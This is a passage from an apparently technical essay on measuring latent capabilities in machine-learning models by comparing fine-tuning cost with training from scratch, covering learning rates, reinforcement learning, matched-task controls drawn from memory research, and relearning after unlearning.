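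*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) traces the problem to the end of pre-training, when developers lower the learning rate. This leaves the weights in a "sharp" region, where small changes to them can greatly change the loss. The researchers fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models to follow instructions. At equal training loss, those fine-tuned with a higher learning rate had lost more of their general abilities. Fine-tuning at a high learning rate usually takes fewer steps, which makes C_ft look small, but it may damage abilities that the held-out questions depend on. Testers should at least try some low rates before they conclude that a model needs a lot of compute to fine-tune.

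Either kind of poor training can change the verdict, so it matters who runs the test. A developer who wants a low R can tune the fresh model for weeks and fine-tune the tested one carelessly. Publishing how many settings the testers tried on each side would make this uneven effort easier to spot. Even then, proving that R is above k requires a lower bound on how much training the fresh model needs, and a failed run shows only that one way of training failed. A verdict of latency therefore always depends partly on a judgement that the testers tried hard enough to train the fresh model.

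### When the fresh model never reaches the target

If the fresh model uses up its budget B without reaching s, R has only a lower bound, B / C_ft. He et al. ran into this case on PASCAL VOC, a smaller set of photographs. The pre-trained network scored 82.7 after 18,000 steps, while the network trained from scratch scored 77.6 after 144,000, and longer training did not close the gap. R in steps is therefore above 8, and on those photographs it may have no finite value. With more photographs, the fresh network might well reach the target, and R could then be measured in examples.

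Reinforcement learning from random weights is a more extreme case. Shen and colleagues call it impractical for reasoning because the model almost never gets a reward. If a random network picks each token uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, its chance of writing a particular five-token answer is about 1 in 3 × 10²³.

Testers can then make the lower bound on R as large as they like by training a fresh model that keeps failing for longer. If C_ft is 1,000 units, a fresh model that still fails after 100,000 units gives R > 100, and one that still fails after 100 million gives R > 100,000. The larger bound mainly reflects how much training the testers were willing to do. It is no better evidence about the tested model, because everyone could have predicted both failures.

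### Does reinforcement learning bring out reasoning or create it?

These bounds matter for a debate that began in 2025. Reinforcement learning has made language models much better at mathematics and programming, and researchers disagree about whether it creates new reasoning skill or brings out skill that the base model (the model after pre-training alone) already had.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained on rewards for verifiably correct answers. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts (k here is not the threshold). The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems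 than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 1%, but with 1,024 attempts at each problem it will probably solve them all. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance on 80 of the problems and no chance on the other 20. Its pass@1 rises to 72%, but more attempts can't raise its score above 80%.

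Yue and colleagues conclude that current methods make existing lines of reasoning more likely without adding new ones. To check for lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model solved 25 of these questions, and for 24 it produced at least one valid chain of reasoning. They also concede that even choosing tokens uniformly at random would find the right reasoning after an astronomical number of attempts. Their case therefore depends on the base models succeeding within a practical number of attempts, here 128 or 1,024.

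Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a newsletter article, reaches a similar view by comparing amounts of training data. It points out that reinforcement learning on a few thousand prompts can far surpass supervised training on millions of worked examples, and takes this as strong evidence that the behaviour was latent. But counting prompts against examples can exaggerate the saving, because the model makes many attempts at each prompt. If a model makes 16 attempts at each of 5,000 prompts, and goes through the prompts 20 times, it makes 1.6 million attempts. At 2,000 tokens each, it writes 3.2 billion tokens. Fourteen million worked examples of 250 tokens come to 3.5 billion, so reinforcement learning here uses 2,800 times fewer prompts than there are examples, but only about 9% fewer tokens. Both kinds of training also start from a pre-trained model,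 so neither shows how much training a fresh model would need.

By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum (a planned order of training tasks) can extend a model's reasoning capacity beyond that of its base model.

A savings test against random weights can't settle whether reinforcement learning only brings out reasoning the base model already has or builds new reasoning out of language and arithmetic that the model learned in pre-training. R has no finite value in either case, because the random network never earns a reward.

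A fresh model that sometimes succeeds would be more useful. If a model's chance of success per attempt is p, it needs about 1/p attempts on average to earn its first reward. A base model with a p of 1% needs about 100 attempts, while an early checkpoint with a p of one in a million needs about a million. Up to the first reward, R is the ratio of the two chances, here 10,000. With such a fresh model, savings in reinforcement learning therefore partly measure how much more likely the base model already was to answer correctly, which is close to what Yue and colleagues mean by reasoning that the base model already has.

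A curriculum complicates the savings test. Easy problems might teach a model skills that raise its chance of solving a hard problem from practically zero to 1%, after which rewards on the hard problem can raise it further. If the whole process takes little training and a fresh model fails at it, the skill counts as latent under the savings test, even though the base model never solved the hard problem. Someone who thinks reinforcement learning created the skill would reject that verdict, with some justification. Testers should also give the fresh model the same curriculum, because it might earn rewards on easy problems even if it never would on hard ones.

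### Runs too expensive to perform

Sometimes the fresh model would probably reach the target, but only with a training run too large to carry out. Testers can then train it on smaller budgets, fit a curve and extend it, though the result is very sensitive to the fit. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is C^−γ, where C is compute and γ is a fitted exponent, and the target is 0.3. If γ is 0.10, the fresh model needs about 170,000 units of compute. If γ is 0.11, it needs about 57,000, and if γ is 0.09, about 650,000. At 100 units, these three curves predict losses of 0.63, 0.60 and 0.66, so small errors in the small runs can change the estimate of R more than tenfold. Hernandez and colleagues tried to predict performance from the similar shapes of learning curves for models of different sizes, but found the predictions too inaccurate to be worthwhile.

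Testers often don't need to extrapolate. If they count compute and let the fresh model use the original pre-training data, repeating the pre-training gives an upper bound on the compute it needs, and the largest failed run gives a lower bound. For example, suppose a model took 10²⁴ operations to pre-train and 10¹⁹ to fine-tune, and a fresh model fails after 10²¹. R is then between 100 and about 100,000, so the capability is latent if the threshold is 50 but not if it is a million. Testers need a longer run or an extrapolation only if the threshold falls between the two bounds on R.

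### Can a model lose a latent capability without changing?

Better training methods make it cheaper to train a fresh model, so R can fall while the tested model sits unchanged on a disk.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how fast this happens. They combined results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, then related the score to training compute F:

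capability = g × ln F + b

Here g is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the training method. Ho and colleagues estimated g as 0.168 from three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. This factor is very uncertain, ranging from 1 (no improvement) to 50, largely because the Llama families give different values of g. Ho and colleagues also assumed that methods improve equally fast at every scale of compute, which they did not have the data to test.

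Suppose a model has an R of 1,000 today and the threshold is 10. If the fresh model's cost falls sixfold each year and the fine-tuning cost stays the same, R drops below 10 in about 2.6 years. At 50-fold a year, it takes 1.2 years. These times are rough because the estimate is for broad capability, and progress on a single narrow task could be faster or slower. Fine-tuning may also become cheaper. If its cost halves each year, R falls threefold a year instead of sixfold, and the capability stays latent for 4.2 years.

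This seems wrong for a property of a model. If a model had a latent ability in chemistry in 2024, a new training method published in 2026 shouldn't change that.

The test has to restrict the methods allowed for the fresh model. If any method were allowed, one could copy a finished set of weights from a file, which takes no training and makes R zero for every model that needs fine-tuning. The least training that any possible method would need is therefore useless as a yardstick. It can't support the response that the model never lost anything and that the discovery only shows earlier testers overestimated how much training the fresh model needs.

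Holding the training method fixed is more promising. Testers name an algorithm, an architecture and a set of allowed data, tune the settings on both sides, and report that R is 1,000 under that method. Later inventions don't make that figure false, and testers can compare models from different years if they use the same method for each. But the fixed method may become a poor measure of what the task requires. Had testers fixed batch normalization for object detection in 2017, pre-trained networks would have kept scoring better for avoiding a problem that researchers had already solved. A fixed method also doesn't show how much advantage stolen weights would give today. It seems best to use the fixed method for claims about what the model contains and current methods for claims about risk, and to date the claims about risk.

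### Where to put the threshold

A fixed cutoff is the simplest choice, and the budget rule needs one, but the same weights can pass or fail depending on the target, as the Python scaling law showed. Any cutoff should at least exceed the ratio that errors alone could produce. If testers think poor tuning might account for a factor of 5 and luck with random weights for a factor of 2, an R below 10 is weak evidence of latent capability. This sets a minimum for k but doesn't identify the point at which a capability becomes latent, if there is one.

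Testers could report the base-10 logarithm of R, so that 1 means tenfold savings and 3 means thousandfold savings, and treat higher values as stronger evidence. An R of 99 and an R of 101 would then get nearly the same score, whereas a cutoff at 100 would put them in different categories. Anyone deciding whether to release a model would still need a cutoff, but could set it according to what is at stake.

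The curve R(s) is the most informative option, because a single value of R can hide how the savings change with the target score. The COCO results give a small example. To reach 40.3 AP, the pre-trained network needed the 180,000-step schedule and the randomly initialized one needed 360,000, so R is 2. R falls to 1.5 at 40.9 AP and to 1 at 41.1. He and colleagues tried only five schedules, and differences of 0.1 AP may be noise, so the exact values mean little. But the decline suggests that pre-training gave the network a head start, not a skill that a randomly initialized network couldn't learn from the same photographs.

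The European Commission already uses a fixed compute ratio for a related purpose in its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI. Someone who modifies another company's model counts as the provider of the modified model, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification takes more than one third of the compute used to train the original. This ratio is C_ft / C_pre, where C_pre is the pre-training compute, and it involves no fresh model.

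A modification that uses more than a third of the original compute must have an R below 4, because R is at most 1 + C_pre / C_ft when the fresh model may repeat the pre-training. A modification that uses less than a third could have a large or small R. Code Llama's 500 billion extra tokens were a quarter of Llama 2's original two trillion, so another company that did the same would have stayed under the one-third threshold, with an R of only about 1.9. The one-third rule is a reasonable way to assign responsibility for substantial work on a model, but it can't be used to tell whether a modifier brought out a latent capability or taught the model something new with little compute.

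### Why a risk assessor may need the cost itself

R is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the costs are. Suppose one dangerous skill costs $100 to fine-tune into a stolen model and $1,000 to train from scratch, while another costs $1 million and $1 billion. The first has an R of 10 and the second an R of 1,000, so with a threshold of 100 only the second counts as latent. But almost anyone could afford to fine-tune the first skill into the model, and very few people could afford to do so with the second.

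The theft makes a difference to people whose budget lies between the two costs. For the first skill, these are people with between $100 and $1,000, because anyone with more could have trained a model without stealing one. For the second, they are organisations with between $1 million and $1 billion. R is the ratio of the two costs, so it doesn't show how large either one is. An assessor worried about lone criminals needs to know whether such people can afford C_ft, and one worried about governments needs to know whether training from scratch would cost more than a government can spend.

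Cheaper training from scratch lowers the top of the range. If the second skill's cost from scratch fell sixfold each year, it would drop from $1 billion to under $5 million in three years, and R would drop below 5. By then the skill would no longer count as latent under the savings test. The stolen weights would give less of an advantage, but far more people could afford to train a model with the skill from scratch.

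## Do large savings show that the capability was already there?

Suppose a student speaks only English but learns every new language ten times faster than other people. Most learners need 3,000 hours to pass an exam in Finnish and she needs 300, so her R is 10. With a threshold of 5, she passes the savings test for latent knowledge of Finnish. She would also pass it for Swahili, and for a language invented next year, even though she knows none of these languages and is just a very good learner.

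Pre-training may help a network learn a task faster without giving it the capability. This is the main difficulty with the test's third premise, that the weights supply the capability itself. A general learning benefit is broader than a shared prerequisite such as English, because it speeds up learning even on tasks that have nothing in common with the training data. Researchers have measured this benefit by pre-training networks on material that contains nothing about the task.

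### Pre-training without relevant content

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned them on new sets of photographs, clip art and doodles. They cut each new picture into square blocks and shuffled the blocks at random. For comparison, they trained networks from random weights on the same scrambled pictures. When each block is a single pixel, shuffling preserves only the mix of pixel values, so anything a network has learned about edges or fur is useless.

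The pre-trained networks still learned faster. Neyshabur and colleagues measured speed by average accuracy on the training pictures over 100 passes. As the pictures were scrambled into smaller blocks, making the pre-training less relevant, the pre-trained networks kept roughly the same speed while the randomly initialized ones slowed drastically. A tester who counted steps might therefore find larger savings on scrambled pictures than on ordinary ones.

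Accuracy on held-out pictures followed a different pattern. The relative advantage of pre-training shrank as the blocks got smaller for photographs and clip art, but not for doodles. This decline fits the idea that the networks were reusing visual features. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) also links gains to reuse, because the transferred weights changed least during fine-tuning where the gains were largest. Savings in steps therefore seem weaker evidence of relevant content than gains in held-out accuracy.

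For language models, Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, asked how much of the benefit of pre-training survives when the data contains no language at all. They gave T5-Small, a transformer with 60 million parameters, different kinds of pre-training and then fine-tuned it on six tasks. These were summarising news, answering questions about a passage, translating Java into C#, predicting the ingredients of a chemical reaction, and two that turn a request into a logical formula. For each task, the share of the benefit recovered is

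(score with this start − score from random weights) / (score with ordinary pre-training − score from random weights)

| Starting point | Average share of the benefit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-training on web text, 524,000 steps | 100% |
| Wikipedia, 10,000 steps | 77% |
| Substituting symbols according to a rule | 67% |
| Deleting repeated tokens from a random sequence | 65% |
| Filling gaps in strings of brackets | 49% |
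| Copying a random sequence | 46% |
| Random weights with the statistics of the network that deletes repeats | 39% |
| Random weights with one setting lowered | 21% |

These figures are shares of a score, so R can't be calculated from them, but they do imply savings. On one set of requests, after training on all 17,000 examples, the random network got 38.6% exactly right and the network pre-trained only on deleting repeats got 71.7%. If the target were 70%, those examples would be enough for the second network but not the first, even though the second network's pre-training included no sentences.

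The last two rows of the table involve no skill. Wu and colleagues got the 39% by drawing new random weights with the same mean and spread as each group of weights in the trained network. This destroys whatever the network had learned and leaves only a better starting point for training. Starting the from-scratch model with weights of the same scale as the trained network's, as Raghu and colleagues did with medical images, should remove this part of the savings.

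The benefit of practice also depends on the task. According to the reported scores, copying recovers 71% of the benefit on those requests but only 15% on questions about a passage. This is probably because names and dates in a request reappear in the formula, so much of that task is copying.

In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) tested the language model GPT-2 on tasks further from language. They trained only about 0.1% of its weights, mostly in the input and output layers, and froze the rest. The fresh model was the same network with random weights in the frozen part. The speed-up is the number of training steps the fresh model took to level off, divided by the number GPT-2 took.

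| Task | Random weights | GPT-2 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a string of bits | 75.8% | 100% | 4 |
| Comparing two strings bit by bit (XOR) | 100% | 100% | 40 |
| Evaluating nested list operations | 34.3% | 38.4% | 3 |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 91.7% | 98.0% | 4 |
| Classifying colour photographs | 61.7% | 68.2% | 1 |
| Classifying grey photographs, one pixel at a time | 36.1% | 38.6% | 2 |
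| Predicting how a protein folds | 9.3% | 12.7% | 1 |

XOR is the clearest case. Both networks reach 100%, so the speed-up is a real savings ratio, and an R of 40 would pass many thresholds. On the other tasks, the random network levelled off at a lower score and might never reach a target such as 100% on recalling bits. But a frozen random network is a weak baseline, and a random network that could change all its weights might have learned XOR in fewer steps.

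More recent studies train language models briefly on artificial data before any text. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) used strings of brackets in which every bracket must close, though not necessarily in nested order. After this training, a model with a billion parameters needed 1.10 billion tokens, brackets included, to reach a loss on English that otherwise took 1.63 billion, an R of about 1.5. Starting with random strings made the models worse at English, so the benefit depends on the kind of artificial data used.

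In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on sequences generated by simple algorithms, such as sorting numbers or merging two lists. The models then reached the same loss with 55% of the usual English text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics, so R was about 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2 respectively. In tests on two-layer transformers, the benefit vanished when they shuffled the sequences and fell sharply when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer. The scale of the weights therefore explains less of the benefit here than it did for Wu and colleagues.

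These ratios are far smaller than the hundreds that Hernandez and colleagues found for Python, so a savings test with a threshold of 100 would exclude them all. But the training on artificial data was very short compared with ordinary pre-training, and savings were measured against targets reached at the end of long runs on text, where savings tend to be small. The same sort of data had much larger effects on particular skills. With equal training on the task itself, a two-layer transformer that had first practised with brackets could pick the right item out of 30 pairs 98% of the time, against 10% without the practice. Other sequences helped with other skills, such as addition. The general benefit is too uneven for one threshold to exclude it everywhere, so testers have to measure it close to the task they care about.

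### How memory researchers dealt with it

Psychologists have had this problem since Hermann Ebbinghaus published his experiments on his own memory in 1885. He learned lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and timed himself learning them again. As Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, explain, he defined savings after a delay t as

Q(t) = (L − L_t) / L

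L is the time Ebbinghaus first needed to learn the material, and L_t is the time he needed to relearn it. One set of lists took him 1,270 seconds to learn. His savings after a day were 0.337, so relearning should take 1,270 × (1 − 0.337), or about 842 seconds. When he instead read such lists 32 times, which took about as long as learning them, he needed 863 seconds to learn them the next day.

The savings ratio is R = L / L_t, which equals 1 / (1 − Q). Ebbinghaus's Q of 0.337 gives an R of about 1.5, and a Q of 0.99 gives an R of 100.

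Murre and Chessa prove that Q doesn't depend on how well the person has to know the list if memory strength grows in proportion to learning time. Ebbinghaus's figures fit that assumption closely. Networks usually improve more and more slowly as they train, which is one reason R changes with the target score.

Ebbinghaus compared himself with himself, so his natural talent for memorising affected his learning and relearning times equally, but practice helped the relearning more. Someone who has spent weeks on nonsense syllables gets better at learning them, and would save time even on a list that had left no trace. Murre and Chessa list this "learning to learn" among the reasons psychologists gave up the method. Ebbinghaus practised for a long time before the real experiment so that he had little left to improve. The single participant in Murre and Dros (2015), *Replication and Analysis of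 Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, also practised first. That remedy isn't available for networks, because the tested model has trained on trillions of tokens and the random one on none.

The psychologist T. O. Nelson found a better control in the 1970s, and *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures* (Groninger and Groninger, 1980) describes and uses it. In that study, 35 students learned 20 pairs of a number and a noun, such as 17 and "queen". Two to four weeks later, they tried to recall the pairs and then to match the numbers with the nouns. The experimenters kept about half of each student's forgotten pairs and re-paired the rest at random, so that 17 might now go with "river". Each student then studied all the pairs once more.

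Students now recalled 38.3% of the unchanged pairs and 25.3% of the altered pairs, among those they had earlier neither recalled nor recognised. Each student learned both sets under the same conditions, with the same kinds of numbers and nouns, so talent, practice and familiarity with the words cannot explain the difference. Only that 13-point difference is evidence that a trace of the old pairs had survived. Without the altered pairs, a researcher might have attributed the whole 38.3% to memory of the old pairs.

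*Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) describes a case that shows both the general and the specific benefit. Denis Cousineau, one of the authors, spent 74 hours in 1998 and 1999 searching displays for certain unfamiliar shapes. When he tried again 22 years later, his response times started at about the level of his twelfth original session. He then trained on new shapes of the same kind, which he had to learn, but he started from a better level than he had in the 1990s. That better start is the general benefit, and his advantage on the old shapes over the new ones is the specific benefit, which comes from what he had retained about the old shapes. Because he trained on the new shapes after 15 more sessions of practice, the comparison probably understates the specific benefit.

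The nearest human parallel to the student who learns languages quickly comes from Bowers, Mattys and Gage (2009), in *Preserved implicit knowledge of a forgotten childhood language*. They trained native English speakers to hear subtle differences between sounds in Hindi or Zulu, which the speakers had known as children but no longer explicitly remembered. Those under 40 relearned the contrasts, while young people who had never had contact with the language did not learn them at all. The first group relearned only the contrasts from their own childhood language, which counts against the idea that they were simply good at hearing speech sounds. But those over 40 relearned nothing, and the result can't show whether they had lost their memory of the sounds or could no longer access it.

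The timing of a comparison matters too. *Early development of abstract language knowledge* cites a study in which adoptees from Korea, after studying Korean for about two years, heard its sounds no better than classmates with no early exposure. The adoptees may have had an early advantage that disappeared as their classmates caught up, so testers should compare learners while they are still learning.

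### Counting only the excess

The same control would work for a network. Testers measure R on the task, then on matched tasks, which resemble it but which the model cannot have met in pre-training. They count only the excess:

excess = R(task) / R(matched tasks)

The student has an R of 10 for Finnish and 10 for a language invented last week, so her excess is 10/10, or 1, which is no evidence of latent Finnish. If someone else had an R of 30 for Finnish and 10 for invented languages, her excess would be 30/10, or 3, and she might already have known some Finnish.

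In an invented example, a model fails to write programs in an old, rarely used programming language. Testers suspect that it learned the language from web pages. After pre-training, they randomly generate three new programming languages with grammars about as complex as the old one's. The target is to solve 60% of held-out exercises.

| Language | Fresh model (examples) | Tested model (examples) | R |
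|---|---|---|---|
| The old language | 2,000,000 | 400 | 5,000 |
| Invented language A | 1,500,000 | 3,000 | 500 |
| Invented language B | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Invented language C | 3,000,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |

Most of the saving behind an R of 5,000 comes from knowing how programming languages work in general. The model also learns languages it has never seen, with savings of about 1,000 (the geometric mean of three languages, which is the cube root of the product of their savings). The excess is the ratio of the two, 5, so an R of 5,000 does not by itself show that the capability was already there.

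Dividing makes more sense than subtracting here, because general and specific benefits probably each reduce the training needed by some factor. If R were 1,100 for the old language and 1,000 for the others, the ratio would be 1.1, a difference well within the error of such measurements. Subtracting would give an excess of 100, which sounds large.

The spread among the invented languages matters as much as their average. If the old language were no different from the three invented ones for the model, it would still show the largest savings of the four one time in four. With 19 invented languages, that chance would fall to one in 20. Three controls are therefore too few for a confident conclusion, even with an excess of 5.

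When the match is exact, the fresh model drops out. Write X for the task and Y for the matched task, and suppose that both cost a fresh model the same amount. Then

excess = [C_fresh(X) / C_pre(X)] / [C_fresh(Y) / C_pre(Y)] = C_pre(Y) / C_pre(X)

where C_pre is the tested model's cost. Testers can then skip the from-scratch run, which is often the most expensive part of the test and sometimes impossible. Nelson's design has the same advantage, since he didn't need a person who had never learned a pair of words. Changing the task is also much cheaper than pre-training a data-filtered model, which is meant to isolate the same thing.

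### Choosing the matched tasks

A control task that is equally hard to learn from scratch is easiest to build for facts. To test whether a model has latent knowledge of which code belongs to which medical term, testers can shuffle the codes among the terms and measure how much longer the model takes to learn the shuffled list. If the real codes are arbitrary, both lists should be equally hard for a randomly initialized network to learn. If similar diseases have similar codes, shuffling removes a pattern that would help any learner, so the extra time overstates the model's latent knowledge.

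If a model partly retains the real code, the shuffled one might also be harder to learn than an entirely new one. Groninger and Groninger guarded against this by re-pairing forgotten words only with other forgotten words, so that pairs the student still remembered couldn't interfere. Testers can do the same by leaving out any term the model already codes correctly.

Skills are harder to match, because a control that is too similar requires the same skill. Suppose testers want to know whether a model has a latent ability to add, and their control is addition with 199 invented symbols in place of numerals. A model that can add will learn the new symbols quickly and show large savings on both tasks, so the excess will measure only its familiarity with ordinary numerals. If the control instead used a rule for combining numbers that didn't involve addition, the excess would also reflect the ability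 to add. By choosing the control, testers therefore decide what counts as the capability and what counts as background, much as the designer of a data filter does.

A control that is too different from the task fails in the opposite way, as the results for GPT-2 show. Suppose a tester took XOR as the task and the other six as controls. The controls' speed-ups have a geometric mean of about 2, so XOR would have an excess of about 19, and the tester would conclude that GPT-2 had specific latent knowledge of XOR. That is hard to believe of a network reading raw bits through a new input layer. Controls such as photographs and proteins are poor matches for XOR. The speed-ups also ignore the lower scores at which the random network levelled off on those six tasks, so they understate the general benefit.

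Other rules for combining two bits would be closer, but only 16 such rules exist, and web text presumably covers the well-known ones. For a very simple task, there may be no similar task that is absent from the pre-training data.

Testers also have to choose the controls before they see the results. Otherwise, someone who tested 50 invented languages could report only those with the lowest R and make almost any skill look latent.

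Even a perfect control shows only what the model contains, not how easily it can be taught a dangerous skill. If a model needs 100 examples to learn any dangerous skill, its excess for each skill is 1, but a thief with 100 examples of the skill he wants can still teach it to the model.

### Skills built from existing parts

Comparing savings across matched tasks separates the model's existing knowledge of a task from its general speed of learning. Some savings can't be clearly attributed to either, because the model has all the parts of a skill but has never combined them.

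Hu and colleagues looked for such parts among their models' attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information from one token to another. After training a model on brackets, they identified the half of its heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. Then they trained the model on English and switched off the other half. It predicted English better than it did with a random half switched off, so it had come to rely on the heads it first used for brackets. Nobody would say that a model trained only on brackets had latent English, although it had some of the components it would later use to predict it.

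*Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier on faces. Detectors for facial features appeared after 100 to 600 pictures, so a savings test would probably classify them as latent. But in the higher layers, images of what each detector responded to before fine-tuning rarely resembled what it responded to afterward. The paper concludes that the network acquired the early face detectors during fine-tuning, although other face detectors developed directly from older ones. The early detectors are fairly direct evidence that fast learning can build something new, though such images might miss an ability that is spread over many detectors.

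Parts can also be present without producing any savings. Jiang and colleagues trained small transformers to copy sequences and then to retrieve items from a list. When they kept only the attention layers from the first stage and reset the other layers to random values, accuracy was 80 percentage points higher than when they kept everything. The first stage had produced useful attention layers, but the weights in other layers had interfered with them.

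Not every such combination should count as latent. Copying, comparing and counting can be combined into an enormous range of algorithms, so a model with these basic operations would count as already having nearly every capability, and the trivialization objection would apply again. But it seems just as wrong to count every combination as new. If a model that already adds perfectly learns to write its answers in Roman numerals, it hasn't learned to add.

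A matched task can also help here if it joins parts that the model cannot have joined before. Suppose a model reads French and can diagnose illnesses from English notes, but can't diagnose from French notes until it has trained on some examples. Testers could teach it an invented cipher until it reads the cipher as well as it reads French, and then train it to diagnose from enciphered notes. If it needs 60 examples for the cipher and 50 for French, it had the parts of the French skill but still had to learn to connect them, and it seems reasonable to call that a new skill that took little training to build. If it needs 60 for the cipher and only 5 for French, pre-training had probably supplied the connection too, and "latent" is the better word. It is difficult to teach the cipher well enough for this comparison. A model that learned it recently may read it as well as French on a test but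 still use it less flexibly, and then French would look latent even if the model had never connected it with medicine.

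## What does the test report when the answer is known in advance?

Researchers can check the savings test on models they have built to either hide or lack a capability. They train one model that has the capability to stop showing it, and they pre-train another without the relevant data so that it never acquires the capability. Both models then fail the task before fine-tuning. If the savings test works, the model with the hidden capability should learn the task much faster than the one that never had it, and two models that both lack it should learn at about the same speed.

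Most of the suitable experiments come from research on unlearning or on the effects of fine-tuning. They rarely report anything like a savings ratio, but they measure how quickly models relearn, and most include a model that lacks the capability, so one can calculate R from several of them.

### Capabilities hidden by fine-tuning

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on a new task until the models seemed to lose an old one, then trained them on the old one again. They built their simplest models with Tracr, a tool that converts a short program directly into the weights of a small transformer, so they knew before any training that these models could count how often the letter *a* appears in a string. They then fine-tuned them to count *b* instead.

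Whether the old capability survived depended on the learning rate used in fine-tuning. After fine-tuning at 0.01, retraining at only 0.0001 brought back the counting of *a*. After fine-tuning at 0.1, which left the model with 0% accuracy on *a*, retraining at 0.001 did not bring it back. Jain and colleagues conclude that the highest rate damaged the capability. Experimenters who try to hide a capability by fine-tuning at too high a rate may therefore destroy it, so a model's training history is not proof of what its weights still contain.

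They also trained transformers of about 3 million parameters on strings from an artificial grammar. In pre-training, these models learned several counting and indexing tasks, including counting *a*, and were then fine-tuned for 10,000 steps to count *b*. A control model learned to count *b* in pre-training and then had to learn to count *a*.

The control needed 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy. Models that had often counted *b* in pre-training went back to counting *a* within 100 to 1,000 steps, so R is between 4.5 and 45. Models that had rarely counted *b* took 3,000 steps, so R is only 1.5. The control also needed a higher learning rate, while the old capability came back even at a low one, so a tester who used the low rate for both would have measured larger savings.

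An R of 1.5 would fail any reasonable threshold. The failure could be a false negative, or fine-tuning could have destroyed part of the capability, as it did in the compiled model. A variant of the experiment helps to distinguish these explanations. Pre-training used three markers to request counting, two of them only for *a*. Fine-tuning then used the third marker to teach the model to count *b*. Afterwards the model could not count *a* when given the third marker, but it counted *a* perfectly when given either of the others, provided that *b* had been common in pre-training. This confirms that the capability can survive under the conditions where relearning was fast, but the experiment doesn't confirm the same for the conditions where relearning was slow.

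Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with more realistic models, which had 91 million parameters and wrote children's stories to order. The instructions could ask for features such as dialogue, foreshadowing or a twist. The researchers tried to remove twists in three ways:

- fine-tuning on stories without twists
- doing the same, but adding requests for a twist to the instructions, so that the model learned to ignore them
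- fine-tuning on stories without twists, but changing every request for foreshadowing into a request for a twist

The control was in effect a data-filtered model, because its pre-training stories contained no twists. All the models then trained on stories with twists. The table shows the percentage of the stories they generated that a classifier judged to have a twist, for the higher of two learning rates used in the removal stage.

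| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without twists | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Trained to ignore requests | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Trained on changed requests | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Control, never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The model trained to ignore requests is the fairest one to compare with the control, since both started at 12%. It reached 56% within 30 steps, while the control was still at 44% after 300, so R is above 10 for a target of 56%. Both models reached 75% between 300 and 3,000 steps, so R for that target could be anything from 0.1 to 10. Nearly all these percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from about 16 stories, and a difference of 10 or 20 points may be luck. The loss on stories with twists is a steadier measure. Within 30 to 300 steps, the fine-tuned models reached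 a loss that the control never reached, so R has no finite value for that target.

### Models with the same outputs

Two of the three story models still wrote more twists than the control before any retraining, so a tester might have suspected a hidden capability from their outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) removed that clue in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and an "oracle" with the same architecture on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities in both languages until almost no difference remained, and did the same with a network that started from random weights. Afterwards, the bilingual model, the only one of the three that had ever learned Korean, predicted it about as badly as the other two.

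When all three trained on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model improved quickly. The other two improved more slowly, at nearly the same speed as each other. The same pattern appeared when the missing skill was multiplication and division, and at every learning rate Lee and colleagues tried. The experiment is close to an ideal check on the savings test. Because the outputs matched, the faster learning must have come from something in the weights that the outputs did not show. The two models without Korean also had an R near 1 relative to each other, as they should. Lee and colleagues report learning curves rather than step counts for a fixed score, so the results don't give an exact R for the hidden case.

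Lee and colleagues then used this finding to remove capabilities. They suppressed Korean or arithmetic with standard unlearning methods, then trained a random network to copy the suppressed model, which is called distillation. In some cases the copy relearned the suppressed skill almost as slowly as the oracle. It resisted relearning less well on arithmetic when the method was RMU, which scrambles a model's internal processing of the unwanted material. After RMU, the suppressed model still answered 6.8% of multiplication and division problems correctly, compared with 1.3% under another method, and some of the skill may have passed to the copy through those answers.

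They also tried destroying only part of the suppressed model. Its new weights were

θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

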